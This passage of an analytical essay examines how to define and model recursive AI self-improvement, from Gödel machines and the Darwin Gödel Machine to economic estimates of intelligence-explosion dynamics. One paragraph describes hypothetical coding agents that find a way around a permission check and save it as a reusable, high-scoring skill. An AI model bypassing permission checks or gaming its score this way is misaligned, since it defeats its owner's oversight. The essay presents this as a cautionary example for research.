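| The trained weights, meaning the numbers that training sets | No, because the weights stay the same | No, because M1's weights stay the same |
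| The weights and the program around them | Yes, if the agent keeps the tool | No, because the running agent is no better |
| The model, its program and the successors it helps to produce | Yes | Yes |
| The whole laboratory, including its staff | Yes, if the laboratory works better as a result | Yes, and it would be if an engineer had fixed the script |

Counting only the weights as the machine is too narrow for our purposes. Weights usually stay fixed after training, so hardly anything a model does in use could count as self-improvement. A definition that includes the whole laboratory is too broad, because AI laboratories were improving their models long before any model could write code. The condition would have been met years ago, and we can't learn anything about machines from whether it is met.

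That leaves the third row, which includes successors and excludes people. It fits how AI improves in practice, because the better model is normally a new one. But M2 counts as M1's self-improvement only if M1 helped to produce it, not just because the same company made both.

A wider boundary can still be useful for studying how AI development works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can happen through a combination of agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, without one AI rewriting itself. But it says that anyone who calls the process autonomous should specify where and how much people are involved.

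The chosen boundary must be the same for both parts of the definition. Otherwise someone could credit a model with general ability and a laboratory with self-improvement, and conclude that a single thing has both.

### Better answers, better systems and better improvers

People use "self-improvement" to mean three different things. The most modest is revising an answer. A model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a better one, but the next user gets the same model. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that saving the better draft doesn't improve the agent either. The agent has improved only if the revision also changes something it can reuse, such as its weights, tools or stored skills.

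Keeping a change that affects later work is more ambitious, but a lasting change is not necessarily an improvement. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once, while the other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task and uses it again. A model trained on the second agent's work may pick up the same habit. The second agent has improved according to its score, but its owner would probably say it has got worse. Any claim of self-improvement therefore needs a standard for "better" as well as a boundary.

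The most ambitious kind of self-improvement is to improve the process that produces improvements. Liu and colleagues call this process the Improver. It proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) calls self-improvement recursive if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next one.

Several surveys from 2026 sort the field by what improves and who drives the improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers this way. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nine dimensions, including who writes each change and what evidence is used to decide whether to keep it. The surveys look similar but differ on where recursive self-improvement begins.

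| Survey | What can improve | Who drives it | What makes it recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Weights, context, memory, skills, code | The agent, a separate "teacher", or both | The system keeps changes to itself and uses the changed system for later tasks and later changes |
| Gong and colleagues | Anything from a single output to the update procedure | The system, to the extent that it sets tasks, gets feedback and selects changes without outside help | Changes reach the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit later changes |
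| Liu and colleagues | Outputs, model, surrounding program, environment, Improver | Feedback from people, the environment, other AI, or feedback methods that themselves evolve | The Improver gets better |
| Chen and colleagues | Behaviour in use, training, the evaluator, research itself | People who review each change, people who audit an automatic signal, or nobody | The system changes its criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard |

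An agent that keeps notes and uses them when writing further notes could qualify under Zhou and colleagues' definition but would fall well short of the others. Two surveys can therefore describe the same system accurately but differ on whether it is recursive.

Most existing systems don't get far along the last column of the table. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so nothing improves the loop itself. Chen and colleagues found that in nearly all the work they surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the results. They call most of it "bounded self-refinement", meaning improvement against a fixed external evaluator. Gong and colleagues warn against treating their dimensions as successive levels. A system can run its whole loop without people while changing very little about itself,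 and another can rewrite its update procedure with a person approving every step.

### A program that proves its changes are good

The purest design for a self-improving program is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed as a way to remove human effort from the search for better algorithms. It takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. It works as follows:

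1. The designer writes an initial program with two parts. One part acts in the world, perhaps not very well, and the other searches for proofs.
2. The designer also supplies axioms, which are formal statements about the hardware, the costs of actions, the environment and the initial program itself. They include a utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, such as its expected total reward over the rest of its life.
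3. The proof searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite of the program and an attempted proof about that rewrite.
4. It continues until it proves that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
5. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

It might seem that the machine could settle for a small improvement and miss a larger one. Schmidhuber shows why it can't, as long as the axioms are consistent. Leaving the program as it is means continuing to search, and that search might later find something better. The machine therefore has to prove

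utility of rewriting now > utility of continuing to search,

and the right-hand side already includes every rewrite it might find later. In this sense each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function. The proof also takes account of how the rewrite will affect later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need one program to improve it, another to improve the improver, and so on.

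The theorem says nothing about how soon the machine will find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some useful changes have no proof and the machine must ignore them. Others have proofs that take too long to find. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If a program 200 bits long could produce the needed proof in 1,000 steps, the searcher might take around

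1,000 × 2^200 ≈ 10^63 steps

to get that far. The machine could replace this searcher with a better one, but only after it had found a proof that doing so was worthwhile. Some proofs should be easy, such as that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth a moment's work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, nevertheless consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial.

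Even a working Gödel machine, which can rewrite all of its own software, might not keep improving. Schmidhuber describes an environment in which the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible forever. There, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because that software is no longer useful.

The machine can also change its utility function only if the new one is better according to the old one. Its original standard therefore still constrains any later one, and the machine seems to count as bounded under Chen and colleagues' distinction. That is a reason not to include their distinction in the self-sustaining-improvement condition. A machine that keeps getting better by the same standard is still improving, and changing the standard could make failure look like success.

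### A program that tests its changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proofs with experiments. Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple coding agent: a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent's own code was also an ordinary software project, so a coding agent could work on it. Each round went like this:

1. A selection program chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent had some chance.
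2. The parent examined records of its attempts at benchmark tasks and proposed a feature to add.
3. It added the feature to its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of coding tasks. If it still ran and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had found ways to view only part of a file, make smaller edits, and attempt a problem several times and pick the best solution. These features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

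The experiment also included a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, so the agents got better at coding but the editor never did. Progress tapered off quickly. In the full version, improved agents edited themselves, and progress continued for longer. This suggests that the changes made the agents better editors than the original, but it doesn't show that each generation was better at editing than the last. In another version, each agent could build only on the most recent one. This also did worse than the full version, because a bad change made all later ones harder.

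Several important parts stayed fixed:

- **The models.** The agents rewrote the code around them but never retrained them.
- **The selection process.** People designed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't alter either.
- **The standard.** People chose the benchmarks that decided what counted as better.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) counts the agents' code and the archive as parts of the changing system, and the model, the repositories and the test feedback as outside resources. If the system were defined as the model's weights alone, no self-improvement would have happened.

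It is also unclear whether the scores measured the ability to self-improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding tasks is better at improving itself, since self-improvement here is a coding task. In the Polyglot run, however, the agents edited themselves using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took the benchmark using o3-mini, so the link between score and self-improvement was indirect. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that benchmark scores do not always match an agent's potential for self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026) addressed a different limitation by putting the part that generates modifications into the same editable program as the part that does the tasks, so that an agent could rewrite both.

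One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept making progress. Their experiment is good evidence that a program can improve itself for 80 rounds, but it provides no evidence about whether the improvement would continue for 8,000 rounds.

### When each improvement makes the next one easier

Sunehag proposes a formal criterion for recursive self-improvement that applies to any of these systems. Take a system and the successor it leads to. There is "positive recursive gain" if both of the following hold:

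1. The system causally helps to produce its successor. Changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor was produced.
2. The successor needs less work than its predecessor for a further improvement of comparable size, or it achieves a bigger one when given the same resources and information.

Recursive self-improvement requires such gains along a chain of generations, with the same boundary, evaluator and way of counting work throughout.

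"Comparable" improvements are the same size relative to the systems that make them. If the goal were instead to score 90 points on some test, a system that already scores 80 might need less work than one that scores 50, even if it were no better at making improvements. Sunehag avoids this problem by requiring each system to improve on itself by the same amount.

His worked example is deliberately small. A program searches an unsorted catalogue of all 16 four-bit words. Each search sorts part of the catalogue, which stays sorted for later searches. With each round, the program can find two more words within a small fixed budget. The four rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 computer instructions. The program meets the criterion because the gain stays the same while the number of instructions keeps falling. It stops after the fourth round because it has no more requests to process. So even a very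 simple and narrow program can meet the criterion for a few generations.

The criterion also implies a limit. Suppose that a system needs w₀ steps of work to make an improvement of a certain size, its successor needs w₁, and so on. If every generation saves work, then

w₀ > w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ.

Steps come in whole numbers, so each generation saves at least one step, and after n savings the cost is at most w₀ − n. But every improvement takes at least one step. So w₀ − n ≥ 1, which gives

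n ≤ w₀ − 1.

A system that starts at five steps can save a step at most four times, because it can't go below one.

For a real AI system w₀ would be huge, but the limit would still matter unless the savings were tiny. If an improvement initially takes 10^20 steps and each generation halves that number, it falls to a single step after about 66 generations. If each generation saves 10%, this takes about 437 generations. The catalogue program made three savings, although the limit would have allowed 734.

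"Sustained" therefore can't mean that improvements of the same size take fewer and fewer steps forever. A longer chain of recursive gains has to involve larger improvements or a change in how much outside information the system gets. But the limit applies only to the reduction in steps, so a machine that needed a million steps for every improvement could go on improving indefinitely. It would fail Sunehag's criterion in the first generation, because its successor would need just as many steps, but it would still be sustaining its own improvement.

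The condition for self-sustaining improvement should therefore include the criterion's causal requirement but not its requirement for savings. The machine must help produce its successors, and the successors must keep getting better, whether faster or more slowly.

### Whether the machine has to understand itself

A paper from July 2026 argues that machines need a particular kind of self-knowledge before they can sustain their own improvement. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call it introspection, by which they mean the ability to simulate one's own operation and use the result to choose modifications. It has nothing to do with consciousness. Their argument has roughly five steps:

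1. John von Neumann argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself, which it both followed as instructions and copied for its offspring.
2. Self-improving AI may have a similar threshold. A system that can't predict what a change to itself will do will accumulate errors and stop improving.
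3. Programs that simulate themselves are possible. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can get hold of its own source code and do any computable thing with it. It could run a copy of itself for a limited time, evaluate the result and write a modified version.
4. A finite, self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a complete description of itself and a means of reading it.
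5. Today's language models haven't been shown to have such a description. They have no established access to their own weights, and what they say about their internal states is often unreliable.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this introspective structure. They add that the structure wouldn't guarantee better performance.

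Their formula for the third step needs a small correction. It equates the behaviour of a program with that of its modified version, but if the two behaved identically, the modification could at most save time or memory. The argument needs a program that *outputs* its modified version, which Kleene's theorem also provides.

The fourth step is more troublesome because it covers only self-contained programs that can modify every part of themselves. A machine could improve for a very long time without changing some of its parts. It also need not be self-contained. An AI agent in a laboratory can look things up, and its training code, data and weights are files on a computer. If it has permission, it can copy or alter those files without containing a description of them.

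The second step is also doubtful, because a system that can't predict the effect of a change can try it and see. The Darwin Gödel Machine did this, and so do engineers who train models now, since they can't work out in their heads what a billion weights will do. M1 could likewise help produce M2 by trying out different training data, without simulating either model. The paper itself explains that von Neumann's machines could evolve through random changes to their descriptions, which requires no prediction.

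As evidence for a threshold, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that current self-improvement methods tend to level off after a few rounds. But they also give other reasons for this, such as unreliable feedback and the degradation of models trained on too much AI-written text. They say this degradation would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Better self-knowledge would probably make self-improvement more efficient, since the machine would waste fewer experiments, but the argument doesn't establish that self-improvement is impossible without it.

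### Four test cases

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used these to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network so that its suggestions were closer to the search's choices and its estimates were closer to the results of the games, and the cycle repeated.

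If AlphaZero is the network together with its training program, it clearly improved itself, and without human games to learn from. It also passes the test of whether a change it keeps alters how it produces the next one, because a better network improves the search, and the search produces the next training data. It does less well under the stricter definitions. The learning rule, the search method and the design of the network all stayed the same, so most of the Improver never changed. It counts as bounded self-refinement under Chen and colleagues' definition, because the rules of the game provided a fixed standard. It probably met Sunehag's criterion for at most part of its training, because its playing strength rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Because it levelled off, it also fails the self-sustaining-improvement condition, and separately, it can only play games.

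**Automated tuning.** Before training a model, engineers choose settings such as how many layers it has and how much to adjust the weights after each example. A tuning program can try many combinations and keep the best. If "the machine" means only the model, then another program is improving it. If the machine also includes the tuner, it has made a lasting improvement to itself, but the tuner is no better at tuning than before.

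Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that fits this case well. It separates programs that only change their own code, programs that improve within a fixed method ("weak" recursive self-improvement), and programs that improve their ability to improve ("strong"). The automatic search for better network designs is weak self-improvement. Tuning comes closer to the strong kind when the tuner works on itself. Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention a 2021 system by Metz and others in which a learned optimiser, a program that adjusts the weights of other networks, helped train itself.

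**AI-designed chips.** Schmidhuber thought a self-improving machine could improve its hardware as well as its software. A Gödel machine with a 100-year lifespan might prove that it should spend ten of those years building itself faster hardware. Today the process is less direct. A specialised program lays out a chip, a factory makes it, and a company uses it to train a chatbot. The layout program has improved the chatbot, or at least made it cheaper to train, but it hasn't improved itself. It would if the company also used the chips to train a better layout program.

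Chips also show that the result can depend on how work is counted. Suppose the new chip runs twice as fast, and the same layout program uses it to design the next chip. The program needs half the time but just as many operations, so by Sunehag's criterion it has made a large saving if work is counted in hours and none if it is counted in operations. He requires the same rule throughout a comparison, which prevents cheating but doesn't settle which rule to use.

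The most important case in 2026 is **engineers using AI to write training code**. It is also the case where people are most likely to misunderstand each other. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May. If that includes code for training later models, Claude is helping to produce its successors.

It is harder to say whether improvement also takes less work, and Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately. Suppose one improvement takes 10,000 hours of engineers' time and 1 million hours of chip time, and the next comparable one takes 4,000 hours of engineers' time and 3 million hours of chip time. Human work has fallen by 60% while machine work has tripled. If engineers' time was the bottleneck, improvements will come sooner, even though the machines are less efficient at producing them.

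If the system includes the whole laboratory, its people and machines are together sustaining their own improvement. If it includes only the machines, whether they sustain their own improvement depends on what the people still do. If people only approve results that the machines would have selected anyway, the machines are already sustaining their own improvement. If the work would stall without people to choose the experiments and notice when the results are wrong, Claude is contributing to an improvement process that it can't yet sustain by itself.

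## Improvement that does not run out

Machines that could do all of a laboratory's research without people would sustain their own improvement only if there was always more to find and they could keep finding it. "Sustain" could mean that improvement never stops, that it never slows down, or that it speeds up.

A machine might double its ability in one year, then take two years for the next doubling, four for the one after, and so on. It would never stop improving and would eventually pass any level anyone names. But because each doubling takes twice as long as the last, after a century its ability would be only about a hundred times what it was at the start.

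Whether the machine's improvement is slowing depends on how one measures it. If its ability starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven. It gains 1 every year, but its percentage growth falls and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Researchers who model AI progress usually measure percentage growth or doublings, and by those measures the machine meets only the weakest of the three meanings of "sustain".

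### Gains that feed on gains

The simplest model of self-improvement is a chain of rounds, in which the machine uses the gain from each round to make the next. Suppose the first round doubles its ability, and each later round yields k times the gain of the one before. Measured in doublings, the gains are

1, k, k², k³, …

If k is below 1, they add up to 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.7, the total is

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + … = 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 doublings,

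which is roughly tenfold. After ten rounds the machine is already 9.4 times as capable as at the start, and all the remaining rounds together can't take it past 10.1. If k is exactly 1, every round brings another doubling, and if k is above 1, every round brings more than the last. In both cases there is no ceiling.

Toby Walsh used a similar chain in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue that self-improvement need not lead to runaway growth in intelligence. In his example, each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If the first gain is half the starting level, the system can improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its starting intelligence, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

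"Never stops" is too weak a definition. In the chain with k = 0.7, there is always another gain, but nobody would say that a machine stuck just below ten times its original ability was sustaining its improvement. The weakest useful definition is that improvement never levels off.

Even a ceiling may not matter much in practice, because its height depends heavily on k. At k = 0.9 the ceiling is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold, and at k = 0.95 it is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold. A machine whose gains are 1, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼ of a doubling, and so on, has no ceiling, but it needs more than 12,000 rounds to become a thousand times better. Most people would worry more about the machine that stops at a millionfold.

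### When software does the research

The chain counts rounds and leaves out how long each one takes. The standard model of AI research adds time. It comes from the economist Charles Jones's theory of how research produces growth, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes its central equation in the form

rate of change of S = δ × R^λ × S^(1 − β).

Here S is the level of AI software, R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant. The other two numbers do most of the work:

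- λ measures the yield of more research effort. It is usually at most 1, because people or machines working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort raises the pace of progress by about 62%.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after software has doubled, the same effort produces a growth rate about 29% lower than before.

Now suppose the hardware is fixed and AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R and dividing by S gives

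growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β).

The ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research, determines how the growth rate changes as software improves. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises. If r is 1, software grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each time the total research done so far doubles, software doubles r times, so if r is 2, it quadruples.

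Take a first doubling of six months. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 times as long as the last. The times form another shrinking series, and they add up to

6/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

(using the unrounded ratio). In the model, software passes every finite level by then. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last, and the total time grows without limit.

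| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for twenty doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times as long | 35 months | 43 months |
| 0 | Equally long | 60 months | 120 months |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times as long | 121 months | 605 months, or about 50 years |

The bottom row has no ceiling, even though r is below 1. In the chain, k below 1 always produced a ceiling because each gain came only from the previous gain. In the research model, the AI researchers keep working whether or not they have just improved, and they keep making discoveries, though more and more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this case "fizzling out", although improvement slows without stopping. The case meets only the weakest of the three meanings of "sustain".

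### Speeding up without reaching infinity

The 46-month result also requires the doublings to become implausibly short. The twentieth takes about 13 days and the fortieth about 20 hours. People or machines would have to finish the experiments and train the new system in that time.

Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because experiments need time to run. In the first case, the fourteenth doubling would reach that limit. After about 39 months, software would be some 8,000 times better than at the start, and from then on it would double once a month. This is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth, because the doublings no longer get shorter.

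In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord makes the general point that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. He concludes that this kind of growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest. People tend to overlook growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. The chain of rounds with k = 1.1 is an example if each round takes a year. Every year brings more doublings than the last, but only a finite number of rounds has happened by any given date.

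*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a related criticism of the standard model. If the number of AI researchers goes to infinity, the model predicts infinite progress almost at once, but even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish. The model is more reliable for predicting whether progress initially speeds up than for predicting what happens after dozens of doublings.

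### What the estimates of r are based on

Nobody can observe λ or β directly, but r is easier to estimate. If software has been growing at a steady rate, the two forces in the equation must have balanced. More research effort pushed the growth rate up by λ times the growth of effort, while harder ideas pulled it down by β times the growth of software. So

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of software,

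which gives

r = λ/β = growth of software / growth of effort.

Tadepalli's own estimate divides the growth in how much useful work AI gets from each unit of compute by the growth in research staff at leading laboratories. The first figure is based mainly on the fall in compute needed to reach a given score on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Pooled with three estimates of progress in training efficiency, it comes to 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying by about 2.5 each year. The growth in research staff is 0.86 a year on the same scale, or about 2.4 times. The result is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Using only the benchmark measure, 1.17 a year, would raise it to about 1.36.

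Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Erdil and colleagues and others from *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The ranges are only roughly comparable because different authors calculated them differently.

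| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

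Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1. The estimates share methods and weaknesses, so the number of them above 1 does not show that acceleration is more likely.

One weakness of the estimates in the table is how they measure effort. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in each field, but language models use ideas from computer vision, and laboratories use ideas from universities, so the count for any one field leaves out some of the effort behind it. They think that including academic research might raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories. They also made an estimate using OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers. Compute grew by about 1.3 a year on the logarithmic scale and staff by 0.85, while training efficiency grew by 1.1. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight,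 r is about 0.96, roughly half their estimate from papers.

Software progress is no easier to measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software and research effort both grow threefold each year, which gives r = 1, exactly on the border. Their software figure comes from a 2024 estimate. Anson Ho, who worked on that estimate, now guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold is about 2.1 times as much growth as threefold, so this change alone would roughly double r. But research effort may also have grown faster than they estimated. Cunningham and colleagues mention OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, but their figure for effort doesn't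 include this.

Tadepalli also questions whether a single r is enough. The simple model assumes that enough copies of a weak AI can always replace a better one, as if enough first-year students could replace a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore measures efficiency (how much work AI gets from its compute on tasks it can already do) separately from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Software progress accelerates in the long run only if the returns on both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, AI still has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, and improving only capability spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli's baseline estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency, which is only just above the threshold, is the likely obstacle.

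Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and progress accelerated in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli points out that this is not the probability that progress will accelerate, since the inputs are noisy and historical and the model may be wrong. The runs also show that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

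### Whether scarce compute caps the loop

AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for their own thinking. If the hardware is fixed, a million AI researchers might produce many ideas and then have to wait for chips to test them. Tadepalli's model leaves out this problem, and the estimates of r in the table give little information about it.

Whether it matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, compute and research labour are substitutes, and cleverer researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one holds up the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case. In terms of λ and β, their conditions are:

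- **If σ is above 1:** λ must be larger than β, as in the simple model.
- **If σ is exactly 1:** (1 − γ)λ must be larger than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research.
- **If σ is below 1:** β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion.

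They then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they looked at how far the firms shifted from people to compute. This gave σ = 2.58, meaning people and compute are strong substitutes.

But researchers may need experiments near the size of the latest models, and those models kept growing, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

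The same data therefore support both sides, and the data are poor. Lacking anything better, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research-and-development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The categories may not match exactly, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

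Ho and Whitfill take the middle case, σ = 1, and give compute a weight of about two-thirds. Only the remaining third of the research effort then grows with the AI workforce, which divides r by three. Their central estimates fall from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Under this assumption, all their central estimates are below 1, so the loop slows down.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so the bottleneck can ease as software improves. This doesn't happen in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because an improvement that makes research runs more efficient does the same for the latest AI system, and the number of full-size experiments stays the same. The disagreement is about which experiments researchers need. Experiments will keep needing less compute if it is enough to test an idea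 at a fixed level of ability, but not if researchers must test it on something close to the biggest system they can train.

Even if compute limits how fast software can progress, the limit can be high. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which compute and labour are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. (With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula gives 2^5 = 32.) Such a limit rules out endless acceleration but still allows a period in which a year's worth of progress at the old rate takes about 12 days.

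A separate bottleneck is the compute used to train the final model. Ho describes a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas in past software progress may be the growing benefit of a few old ideas as training runs got bigger. That part of the progress would stop if hardware stayed fixed.

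Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is fixed at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and ability reaches 10,000. After that, A can increase forever without making any difference. Ho doesn't think the evidence for this bottleneck is conclusive. The comparison used small experiments, and models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better training data. He still leans against an explosion because he expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but gives something like a 15% chance to a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within one year of automated research.

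All of this assumes fixed hardware, which is a modelling choice. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, and better AI brings in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model and find that it could push the whole system past the threshold even if software alone fell short. Improvement through this loop would be slower, because it depends on factories and power stations, and it would involve many people.

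### The case for fading returns

Outside AI, research has been getting harder for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found that steady progress requires ever more research effort. AI has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data, each of which can be done only once. The philosopher David Thorstad made the growing difficulty of finding ideas one of his main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, along with bottlenecks and physical limits.

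The standard model already accounts for Bloom's finding with a positive β, so the finding doesn't settle the matter. The disagreement is over whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Better AI software supplies more research effort, so the AI industry could accelerate even with the same β as farming, where better seeds add little to research effort.

Walsh doubts that the feedback follows from intelligence. He argues that being able to do a task is different from being able to get better at it. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to improve how they learn, and in 2016 Walsh could fairly say that deep learning had become better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That observation is now out of date. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system based on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the training time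 of language models by 1%. Walsh's distinction still holds, though, and a 1% saving is far from self-sustaining improvement.

Walsh also quotes the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen on the "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists understand a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. For some problems, the work required also grows faster than machines are likely to improve. If solving a puzzle of size n takes 2^n steps, a computer twice as fast can handle a puzzle only one unit larger. Walsh concedes that AI often gets round such obstacles with methods that are good enough in practice. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway self-improvement.

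Physics sets limits as well, but they are distant. Hutter points out that today's computers are so far from them that reaching them would transform the world anyway. Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limit, which is about 20 to 53 doublings. In the case where λ − β is 0.2, software would reach the lower limit after 43 months and the upper one just before month 46. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance of an explosion fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it fitting more than ten years into that time.

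Intelligence may have a ceiling. Hutter points out that noughts and crosses has an optimal strategy, and no player can be more intelligent than one who follows it. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but computing it is infeasible, so a program can keep getting closer without reaching it. The real world is much more complex than chess, and it is unclear whether it has a ceiling in the same sense. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale but can't rule it out. He finds an intelligence explosion with fixed computing resources implausible, even if algorithms improve. He bases this view on judgement rather than calculation, and it conflicts with every estimate of r above 1.

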